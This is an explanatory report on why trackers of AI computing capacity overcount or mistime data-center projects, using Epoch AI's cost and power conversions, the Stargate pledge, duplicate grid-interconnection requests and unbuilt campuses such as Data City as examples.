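# Announced but Unbuilt AI Data Centers as a Source of Error in Tracking Computing Capacity

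## What do compute trackers count, and how does an unbuilt project get in?

AI computing capacity, or "compute", is the capacity of specialized chips to train and run AI models. The chips sit in data centers, which are buildings full of servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A compute tracker is an organization or dataset that follows data center projects and estimates how much computing capacity exists, where it is, who uses it and how fast it grows. Trackers piece their estimates together from permits, company statements and satellite images because nobody keeps a complete public register. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) could not find out how many data centers companies built in 2025. Someone who works on data center deals for a large technology company told him that firms treat some of the necessary information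 as a trade secret.

Several organizations track data centers, for different purposes. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs an open database that covered 99 AI data centers in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The research firm SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 facilities for its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which it sells to chip suppliers, investors and hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers. Energy analysts track data centers to predict electricity demand. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie keeps a dataset of US projects, and Cleanview, an energy-data company, describes a similar list in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

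The US government is only starting to survey energy use at data centers. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies. It found 196 companies running data centers in the three pilot regions and asked each to report on at least one site. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the agency plans to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey.

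States would need such counts for any agreement that limits large-scale AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide compliance checking into confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. The second task requires an account of every known AI data center and some assurance that nobody has a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make the same point about agreements that set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors who do not know where the capacity is can monitor only what its owners choose to show. Data center counts are one input, and perhaps not the best one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that inspectors will get further by following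 chips through the supply chain than by searching for secret buildings.

A government also wants to know how much computing capacity its rivals will have in two years, whether or not it has signed an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends that policymakers use imagery of foreign sites for competition analysis and strategic forecasting. Most of the errors caused by unbuilt projects occur in forecasts like these.

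### Dollars, megawatts and chips

Trackers use four units. Dollars measure the cost of a site. Facility power is the electrical power the whole site needs, including cooling and losses, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). IT power is the part available to the computing equipment. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, needed to match its peak performance.

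One entry in Epoch AI's database has all four. It describes OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026, when two of its buildings were running: $7.8 billion of capital cost, 288 MW of facility power, 206 MW of IT power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's formulas connect the last three:

- Facility power = IT power × an overhead factor, by default 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators
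- H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

For dollars Epoch uses a flat rate, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking.

The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt depends on the chip. In late November 2026, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene had less power, 824 MW, but more compute, 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene therefore had about 57% more compute per megawatt than New Carlisle.

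Companies usually announce a dollar figure or the power of the finished campus, and less often a chip count. They often don't say whether the power figure covers the whole facility or only the IT equipment. Mistaking a gigawatt of facility power for a gigawatt of IT power overstates the compute by 20 to 40% on Epoch's default factors, even if the project is built as planned. Epoch has no hardware details for most sites, so it infers the chips from what the owner has been buying.

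### From announcement to operation

Most trackers first count a project when it is announced with a place, a total and a date, though everything else may still be undecided. Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions* lists the stages that Wood Mackenzie uses. The earliest, "Disclosed", requires only an official filing or a press release about what looks like a concrete project. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) looked up one such project for SemiAnalysis: Data City, a 5 GW campus announced by a company called Energy Abundance, with 300 MW due in 2026. They found a website with little beyond a contact button, no news since the announcement, and no sign of work in satellite images.

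Next, the developer buys land, leases it or signs an exclusivity agreement, and may need the local government to rezone it. It is not yet known whether the site will get power or whether anyone will rent it. The developer may also choose a different site, since large operators hold land in several places and do not develop all of it.

The power agreement resolves more uncertainty about a project than any earlier step. A developer starts by filing an interconnection request, which asks a utility or grid operator to connect a large new consumer but commits the utility to very little. Grid work is also slow. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) gives about two years to make a campus ready and 5 to 10 years for major substation or transmission work. Some developers plan to generate power from gas on site instead, which requires separate permits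 and sometimes a dedicated pipeline. Even with a signed agreement, the date for full power can shift by years.

Trackers can learn what a developer intends from its building, air quality and water permits. An air permit usually lists the backup generators, and their combined capacity roughly indicates the planned size of the site. But a permit does not commit the developer to building every phase, and the plans behind it can go out of date.

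Clearing the site is the first step that a satellite can see. A project counts as under construction from this point, when physical work on the data center itself is visible or documented. A ceremony or a land purchase is not enough. The number of buildings may still change. Builders then add foundations, steel and a roof, which together make the shell. A shell is evidence of spending, but it has no computing capacity and can be finished long before the mechanical and electrical work. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw in satellite images that DataOne, a developer building a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, put up its shell remarkably fast. The mechanical and electrical work took far longer. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW had power in mid-December.

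When cooling units and a substation appear, a tracker can estimate IT power by counting equipment, but it is still uncertain which chips will go in, when, and for whom. The chips can't be seen from outside, and they must be tested after installation, so a building that looks finished may not be running. In March 2026, Epoch's analysts judged that buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete but were not fully operational. Capacity is operational when it has power, cooling and installed chips and can run workloads. Even then the user may be unknown, because AI companies often rent from cloud companies on secret terms.

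SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole sequence can take more than four years from the purchase of land, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Big campuses also open one building at a time, so a tracker that gives a project a single status and a single number loses the information that its buildings are at different stages.

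### Four ways to miscount one campus

*Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) lists three things that planners cannot know about an announced project: its timing, its scale and whether anyone will complete it. Double counting is a fourth source of error. The four errors behave differently, as a hypothetical example can illustrate.

Suppose a developer announces a campus with 1 GW of IT power and says all of it will open in 20 months. A tracker enters the announced capacity and date in its forecast, never corrects the entry, and counts operating capacity separately.

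| What happens to the campus | Operating count today | Forecast for 2 years ahead | Forecast for 4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds it | Correct | 1 GW too high | 1 GW too high |
| It opens 18 months late | Correct | 1 GW too high | Correct |
| It opens on time with 300 MW and stays that size | Correct | 0.7 GW too high | 0.7 GW too high |
| It opens on time and in full, but the tracker lists it twice | Correct | 1 GW too high | 1 GW too high |

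A campus that opens late and one that is never built cause the same error in a two-year forecast, and a tracker can tell them apart only by waiting or by checking the site. Errors also add up, so a 1 GW campus that is listed twice and opens late makes the two-year forecast 2 GW too high.

The operating count is correct in every row only because the tracker excluded announced capacity, meaning whatever someone has said will be built. If it had treated the announcement as existing capacity, today's count would be 1 GW too high, or 2 GW with the double entry. A less obvious error would occur later if the tracker marked the campus "operational" at its advertised size when the first 300 MW started up. The count of present capacity would then be 0.7 GW too high, even though the site exists. Forecasters make a similar mistake. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas,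 with a first phase of 50 MW due in 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that had the entire 1.2 GW coming online that year.

Double entries come from the way developers look for sites. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes their incentive to open inquiries with more than one utility before they commit to a location. Each utility may then include the same campus in its forecast. Each forecast can be reasonable for its own territory, but adding them together counts the campus more than once. Wood Mackenzie guards against a simpler form of double counting by giving all announcements about one data center the same project number. That works as long as the analyst can tell which announcements belong together, which is harder when developers operate behind holding companies. Cleanview gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta.

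### Why forecasts suffer most

An operating site has an address, cooling equipment and a power supply, so a careful count of operating sites is unlikely to include an unbuilt campus, and a duplicate shows up as two entries at one location. Estimates of each site's capacity are still imprecise. Epoch's analysis suggests that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. The estimates can be too high or too low, so their errors partly cancel across many sites unless the method is biased in one direction.

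All four errors make a forecast too high. Plans sometimes grow or speed up, but that offsets little of the error if Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) correctly predicts that operators will use only a quarter of the planned power it identified.

Forecasts can be wrong even when every site is real. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five US sites likely to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Epoch's table of late November 2026 lists IT power, which must be multiplied by Epoch's overhead factors to estimate facility power. By that estimate, New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2, in Memphis, had passed 1 GW. Meta's Prometheus campus, with 676 MW of IT power, had a facility power of 811 to 946 MW. Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch had called borderline and now seems to list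 as Fairwater Atlanta, had 763 to 890 MW. Either the two sites are running late or Epoch has revised its estimate of their size.

Leaving out doubtful projects can make a tracker's forecast too low. If a country has 10 GW in operation and plans ten campuses like the invented one, and three of them open on time, it will have 13 GW after two years. A forecaster who counts all ten campuses predicts 20 GW, and one who counts none predicts 10 GW. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. According to its own figures, a site can reach 1 GW as little as a year after construction starts, so a campus where work begins six months from now could be running within two years but be missing from a two-year forecast made today.

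A dataset can include speculative projects and also miss real ones. In spring 2026 Bloomberg reported figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to come online in the US that year but found only about 5 GW of it under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis objected that much of the rest was speculative, announced without the necessary finance, grid studies or equipment, and that no serious forecast would have included it in 2026. They also objected that 5 GW was far too low, because the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than that under construction. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and outsiders cannot check its site-level figures without buying it. Still, a list that starts from public announcements will tend to make both errors, because newcomers publicize projects they have barely begun and established companies hide theirs.

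## How much computing capacity does a headline investment figure buy?

Many data center programs are announced as an amount of money. A well-known case is Stargate, which OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced on January 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took financial responsibility. The announcement contained no figure for power or chips.

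The funders had lined up only a small part of the money. The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, according to a Reuters story in The Edge Malaysia (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Financial Times report that put the initial commitments at about $15 billion each, with the rest to come from existing investors and debt. The two lead partners would therefore provide $30 to $38 billion, or 6 to 8% of the headline figure. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, claimed SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", and that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman denied it. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis thought both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money but the first campus, at Abilene, was already under construction.

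Builders started clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before the Stargate announcement, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that it was probably an Oracle project on a site leased from the developer Crusoe. A tracker that already listed Abilene and then added Stargate as a new entry would have counted the campus twice.

### From dollars to gigawatts

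Epoch AI allows $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for construction, including land and utility works. At the full rate, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts. The same sum would be enough for about 42 gigawatts if it covered only construction, or about 19 gigawatts if it covered only the other $26 billion per gigawatt.

| What the $500 billion pays for | Cost per GW of IT power | IT power |
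|---|---|---|
| Everything | $38 billion | 13 GW |
| Servers and networking only | $26 billion | 19 GW |
| Construction only | $12 billion | 42 GW |

All three readings describe ways that companies spend money. A cloud company that rents a finished building buys only the servers, and a developer that leases its buildings to others may pay only for construction. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote "AI infrastructure", which fits any of the three, so readers could not tell from the headline alone which row applied.

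The rates are uncertain too, especially for construction. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* puts the cost of a typical powered shell, an empty building with its power supply, at $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, a little below Epoch's figure. But Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of his company's data centers, including the gas plants that power them, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt. At that construction cost, a fully equipped gigawatt costs about $45 billion, and $500 billion pays for 11 GW.

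The computing capacity that the money buys also depends on when it is spent, because Epoch holds the cost per watt constant while newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch estimates that Abilene has about 1.0 million H100-equivalents for $31.2 billion. For another Texas site, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects 2.5 million for $32.5 billion, because builders are not likely to finish it until the end of 2028. At Abilene's ratio, $500 billion would pay for 16 million H100-equivalents, and at Milam's it would pay for 38 million. A program that spends most of its money in its last year therefore gets far more compute than one that spends it early, but the headline figure doesn't include a schedule.

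In July 2025, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. An analyst who had applied Epoch's all-inclusive rate in January would have forecast about a third more than 10 GW. The difference could come from power plants, financing, running costs or more expensive hardware. OpenAI also didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that figures for individual sites included both. For example, the developer Vantage gave 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch converted to about 2 GW of facility power.

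The ambiguity gets worse when analysts add up many headline figures. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData valued the data center projects announced in 2025 at $1.4 trillion, up from $304.4 billion for those announced in 2023. At Epoch's rates, $1.4 trillion would pay for 37 GW of fully equipped data centers, or 117 GW if the total covers only construction.

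### What Stargate has built

Six months after the announcement, the company that was supposed to invest the $500 billion had made no deals to build data centers, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. OpenAI instead made its own agreement with Oracle in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW. In September, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites, which it said brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion in investment over three years.

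In April 2026 OpenAI said it had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW by 2029 (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that "securing" meant signing contracts, and that Stargate had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* reported that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. In the same month, Epoch AI estimated that 0.3 GW of facility power was running across the seven US sites it counts as Stargate, having revised the figure down from the 0.6 GW it had published a few days earlier.

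Much more was running by November 2026, all of it at Abilene as far as Epoch AI's site data and the companies' statements show. In September, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch estimates that the last two started up around November 1, which would bring the total to 824 MW. That total is a reasonable guess, but only the 618 MW is confirmed, because Epoch inferred the start date from the pace of earlier buildings and Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

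Shackelford County is probably next, since Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia chips there within weeks. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* describes construction as well underway, though until November the power company's permit covered only 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. The other sites are further behind. Milam County had no running capacity in July. Port Washington had none in mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* recorded two buildings with about half a roof each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed the New Mexico campus as under construction in September and projected full operation in late 2028.

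After 22 of the 48 months, the operating capacity is worth roughly $31 billion on Epoch's estimate, about 6% of the $500 billion pledged. The share already spent is higher, because half-built campuses have cost money without adding any capacity. In April, Epoch expected the seven sites to exceed 9 GW of facility power by 2029. At Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $270 billion, a little over half of the pledge.

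### Ceilings and rent

Within days of the announcement, the $500 billion had been described as a target, a minimum and a maximum. OpenAI said it "intends" to invest that amount, President Trump promised "$500 billion, at least", and SiliconANGLE wrote "up to" $500 billion. A spreadsheet with one column for investment would record the same number for all three.

Capacity figures have the same problem. The agreement with Oracle was for "up to" 4.5 GW. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the sites in Milam County and Lordstown, Ohio, "can scale to" 1.5 GW within 18 months. In another subtotal, it included a "potential expansion" of 600 MW near Abilene, which it later turned down. SoftBank had expected the Lordstown site to open in 2026, but in April 2026 Epoch AI saw some cleared land there and no large data center under construction. Trackers would do better to record such figures as upper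 limits than as forecasts.

Some headline amounts include rent. OpenAI valued its Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. Building and equipping the partnership's 4.5 GW would cost about $171 billion at Epoch's rate, even if all of it were IT power. The rest presumably includes electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

A lease at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, shows how large the effect can be. Heffernan's *SpaceX* cites press reports that Anthropic rents the whole site, a little over 300 MW, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Treating that total as capital spending and dividing it by $38 billion per gigawatt would give 1.2 GW, about four times the real capacity. The total also depends on the tenant staying. Google's lease with the same landlord is worth nearly $29.5 billion on paper, but either side can reportedly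 end it on 90 days' notice after the initial ramp-up.

### One campus in several pledges

Several companies pay for a large campus, and each may announce its own contribution. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the campus, a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and has reportedly guaranteed up to $105 billion. The campus is also supposed to house Nvidia chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

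A tracker could easily count this one campus, whose first 800 MW is due in 2028, three times: as an OpenAI project, a SoftBank project and an Nvidia investment. Adding the dollar amounts would also be wrong. Nvidia's guarantee pays out only if OpenAI gives up the lease, nobody else takes it and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. The guarantee makes the campus easier to finance but does not fund any additional computing capacity. The $1.5 billion stake is actual funding, but SB Energy may spend it on the campus, in which case the construction cost already includes it.

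Money can also circulate between the partners. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, that OpenAI would lease a 1.2 GW data center from SB Energy, and that SB Energy would become a major customer of OpenAI. OpenAI described these deals as building on the $500 billion Stargate commitment. It is best to count the data center itself, which is the Milam County site already on Epoch's list.

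Reporters following a deal sometimes cannot tell whether two figures overlap. A few weeks before the July agreement, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year in revenue. The trade site Fierce Network asked Oracle whether this was the same deal, but had no answer when it published *Oracle takes a 4.5GW bite out of OpenAI's Stargate project*. SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son had pledged $100 billion of US investment in December 2024, and Futuriom (2025) could not establish whether Stargate's first $100 billion was the same money. An earlier $50 billion pledge by Son, made before Trump's first term, included a large stake in the office-sharing company WeWork, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?*, so it was not all for technology infrastructure.

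Governments also announce projects that companies fund. Trump presented Stargate at the White House, although the Financial Times' sources said that it would receive no government funding. If a government lists such a project among the investments it has attracted, it counts the companies' money a second time. National announcements also depend on terms that are still being negotiated. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center in Kenya. GlobalData's analysts, writing in MEED, reported in 2026 that the project had been delayed in May, after talks about payment guarantees from the Kenyan government broke down, and might shrink. At Epoch's rates, $1 billion pays for 26 MW of equipped data center or 83 MW of empty buildings. OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the United Kingdom and blamed energy costs.

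### Capital spending as a check

Capital spending, or capital expenditure, is what a company has spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Listed companies report it every quarter, and auditors check the annual accounts. It is firmer evidence than a pledge because the company has already bought something. Adding up capital spending also avoids much of the double counting, since a server normally appears only in the accounts of the company that bought it. Long leases are an exception, because the same building can appear in both the landlord's figure and the tenant's if the tenant includes leases in the total it quotes to investors.

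Readers still need the conversion table to estimate capacity from an audited total. A company that spent $38 billion on data centers may have added 1 GW of fully equipped capacity, 1.5 GW of servers in rented buildings, or 3.2 GW of buildings for other companies to fill. The total may also include offices, warehouses and ordinary servers, and it usually combines sites in many countries. Spending also comes before operation. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running about a quarter after their sale, while companies pay for land and buildings much earlier.

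Abilene shows why company accounts cannot be used to locate computing capacity. On Epoch's cost split, Oracle's chips and networking there would cost about $21 billion, and the site and buildings about $10 billion. Oracle would report its share within a company-wide total, and the developer's side would record the rest. OpenAI, which uses the whole campus, might record neither as its own capital spending. In that case, an analyst who used OpenAI's capital spending to find its compute would miss its largest campus.

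A few companies publish figures that are more useful than investment totals. According to Heffernan, SpaceX, which owns Colossus, reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" for June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. The company multiplies the number of chips it has installed by their power draw, so readers don't have to estimate capacity from dollars. However, quarterly reports are not audited, and the figure covers the whole company. It also includes capacity that Anthropic rents, so adding it to Anthropic's capacity would count some of it twice.

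### When the headline was roughly right

Dismissing the Stargate pledge in January 2025 would have been a mistake too. The doubts about SoftBank's money were justified, but OpenAI has since trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene, and Oracle says the financing for its OpenAI contract is now complete. OpenAI also signed contracts for its 10 GW about three years early. These contracts commit companies that have built large data centers before, but they don't count as operating capacity.

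Plans by the largest companies to build for themselves seem to be more reliable still. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that its forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of the year had changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for colocation, where a company rents space in someone else's data center, had changed by less than 5%. Widespread delays should have forced larger revisions, though a stable forecast can still be inaccurate. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, planned for 5 GW, had 1,632 MW of IT power running by October 2026, according to Epoch data that Heffernan cites.

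The Ohio campus could take OpenAI past its original figure, since Epoch's seven sites and a 10 GW campus would together cost about $570 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt. But OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to last until 2032, three years after the original four-year period ends. A forecast of 13 GW of IT power for January 2029 is therefore probably too high, though some of that capacity has already been built.

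## Why do developers announce campuses they may never build?

Companies have announced 780 GW of data center projects in the United States, according to Aurora Energy Research's count in Latitude Media's *How much of the data center power pipeline is real* (2026). Electricity demand in the whole country peaks at 759 GW. Oliver Kerr, Aurora's managing director for North America, told a conference that the total was not realistic, according to Miller's *Data Centers and Power* (2026). Developers keep adding to it because an announcement or a request for power costs very little compared with a campus, and it can benefit them even if nobody builds anything.

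### A cheap place in the queue

Pending interconnection requests form a queue. Karl Rábago, a consultant and former Texas utility commissioner, explained to Utility Dive why developers file so many of them. A place in the queue costs them less than it is worth, even after they allow for the chance that they will never use it. Filing therefore pays whenever:

- Fee < probability of using the place × value of the place if used

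Suppose a place is worth $10 million to a developer who builds there. If the fee is $100,000, filing makes sense if the chance of building is above 1%.

Applying to connect a campus to the grid can cost very little compared with building it. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Energy, reports that the Texas grid operator asked for a refundable deposit of $14,000 to study any project above 75 MW. A campus with 300 MW of IT power would cost about $11.4 billion at Epoch AI's rate, so the deposit was about a millionth of the cost. Texas has since set a minimum study fee of $100,000, which is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost.

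Some developers request a grid connection to get information. Utilities publish little about where the grid has room, so a request may be the easiest way to learn what a connection would cost and how long it would take. Powell and colleagues found that many utilities treat such inquiries as formal applications and spend time studying them. Applying to several utilities also helps a developer bargain, since each utility knows it could lose the customer. Investor-owned utilities have a reason to welcome these requests because they earn a profit on new infrastructure, but regulators may not let them recover the cost of equipment that nobody uses.

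### One campus, four utilities

A data center can go almost anywhere that has reliable power and fast internet, so a developer rarely depends on one utility. For example, a developer might want to build a single 300 MW campus for a tenant with a fixed deadline. If four utilities could supply the campus, and each independently has a 40% chance of connecting it in time, asking all four instead of one raises the chance of success from 40% to 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). At $100,000 per request, the three extra requests cost $300,000, a small expense for a project worth billions.

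The capacity on paper then grows as follows:

1. The developer files four requests, perhaps through four holding companies. Each utility records 300 MW, so the queues now contain 1,200 MW.
2. The utilities update their forecasts. Powell and colleagues cite a survey in which 10 of 24 utilities included the full requested capacity of data centers, 8 included a reduced amount and 6 left the requests out. If two of the four utilities count the campus in full, one counts half of it and one ignores it, their forecasts add up to 750 MW.
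3. One utility offers power in time, and the developer signs. The other three requests might be useful for a later campus, and keeping them costs little, so 900 MW may stay in the queues.
4. The developer eventually withdraws the spare requests. The three utilities may then have to redo studies for other customers, because those studies assumed a 300 MW neighbor.

There is also a 13% chance that no utility can connect the campus in time, in which case 1,200 MW of requests produce no data center.

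Competition for tenants multiplies the requests again. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) describes how a tenant might invite proposals for a 200 MW site and three developers might each apply for the power as part of their bids. If three developers were competing for the tenant in the example above, and each asked four utilities for power, the queues would contain 12 requests totaling 3,600 MW for one 300 MW campus. The requests would still be honest, because each developer would build 300 MW if it won the tenant and got the power.

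Filing in several places is a reasonable response to slow utilities. Jason Carolan of the developer Flexential told Latitude Media that a few years ago his company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. It now sells space two or three years in advance and asks power companies for their plans for the next five to seven years. It often talks to several of them at once to find out which will supply power first. If each utility took a year to answer, a developer who asked four of them one at a time could wait four years and lose the tenant.

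Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google also propose several times more projects than they are likely to need. A duplicate request is therefore weak evidence that a developer isn't serious.

Both buyers and utilities have trouble identifying duplicate projects. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Latitude Media that technology companies receive the same project in several bids and take a while to notice. Zachary Ruzycki, planning director at the Minnesota cooperative Great River Energy, suspected that some of the requests he received were duplicates but had no good way to tell which ones.

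### Where "five to ten times" comes from

Atkinson told Utility Dive in 2025 that, by a conservative estimate, there are five to ten times as many requests as data centers "actually being built". Her estimate has been widely repeated, but the article gives no data to support it, and her company sells software to the affected industry.

The comparison is also a poor measure of how many requests are phantoms. Suppose every request is genuine, and each project waits five years for power and then takes one year to build. If developers file at a steady rate, five projects will be waiting for every one under construction, even though all of them will eventually open. Atkinson also counted requests rather than megawatts, so the ratio is little help in estimating capacity.

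The estimate has become stronger as others have repeated it. Powell and colleagues write that some analysts see up to ten times as many requests as data centers that companies will *ultimately* build. They cite other publications for this and have no count of their own. Because the figure appears in a national laboratory's study, readers could easily mistake it for an independent result.

Australia has a better documented estimate. Its energy market operator received requests for 44 GW of data center capacity in the first half of 2025. The network companies considered 14 GW of this unlikely to proceed. The operator and Oxford Economics also removed apparent duplicates and projects with too little evidence, which left 7.9 GW. The requested capacity was therefore 5.6 times the remaining capacity. The 7.9 GW figure is still a judgment about which projects will go ahead, and Amazon's cloud division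 commissioned the briefing that describes it.

Withdrawals suggest a lower minimum ratio of requests to projects. Brian Fitzsimons, whose company GridUnity makes software for processing requests, told Latitude Media that one of the largest US utilities had nearly 30% of its 2024 applications canceled. If all the remaining applications led to projects, there would be about 1.4 requests per project. Many of them will presumably fail too, so the true ratio is higher. Five to ten is a plausible guess for some regions, but dividing a national queue by, say, seven would not give a reliable forecast.

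### Land, tenants and votes

A developer can also profit without building. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a growing business in selling or leasing "powered land", meaning sites that already have a grid connection or are expected to get one soon. Owners have a strong incentive to file early and advertise the largest campus the land could hold, even though the buyer will decide later what, if anything, to build there.

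Publicity matters most to newcomers. They need a tenant, a lender and a power supply, and each is easier to get once the other two are in place. An early announcement is one way to start talks with potential tenants, lenders and power suppliers. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a campus of up to 400 MW in Texas, with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for partners and customers. A year later, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of the project.

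A developer can use a big plan to attract investors before it has a tenant. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that Fermi America went public in the same month that workers began clearing land for its giant campus, and later paused construction. Its chief executive stepped down in 2026 after struggling to find a main tenant, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* (2026). But a new company might never get money, power or a customer if it waited until it had all three to announce its plans.

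Government officials also benefit from large numbers. In June 2025, Pennsylvania's governor Josh Shapiro celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers as the largest private investment in the state's history, according to Townhall's *From 'All In' to Tap the Brakes* (2026). Officials get credit when a project is announced, while any shortfall appears years later, possibly under a successor. A large planned investment also makes a large tax break easier to defend.

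Once data centers become unpopular, politicians can gain by blocking them, and the easiest projects to block are those that nobody was going to build. Trackers may then record such a project's capacity twice, first as growth and later as a cancellation.

### Three campuses with little behind them

Data City is the Texas project where Knuhtsen and colleagues found no visible work. Energy Abundance (2025) announced it on March 21, 2025, as a 5 GW campus on 50,000 acres near Laredo, though a picture caption in the same press release says 6 GW. The company, which had recently changed its name from Green Hydrogen International, planned to power the campus with natural gas, wind and solar at first, and later switch to hydrogen from its own neighboring project. According to Data Center Dynamics' *5GW data center with behind-the-meter hydrogen power planned for Laredo, Texas*, the first phase of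 the hydrogen project would not open until 2028, and the company had given no date for the full 5 GW.

The developer of Data City, Texas gave a date for only 300 MW of the planned 5 GW, promising it in 2026. Baxtel's *Data City Texas*, an entry in an industry directory, found no reports of construction, a permit or a local application as of November 2026. The developer had not disclosed the site. Cleanview lists the 300 MW as planned for 2026 and the other 4,700 MW as an expansion without a date. This split limits the error in a 2026 forecast to 300 MW, but a total of all announced capacity still includes the full 5 GW.

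Kevin O'Leary, an investor best known for the television show *Shark Tank*, announced one of the world's largest data center projects in Utah in February 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that the market paid little attention because it was unclear how he would pay for the campus or power it. In June, Utah Senate President Stuart Adams, who had at first supported the project, demanded that O'Leary cut its size by three-quarters. O'Leary eventually agreed to shrink it, but local voters still rejected Adams and two county commissioners in their primary elections over the project.

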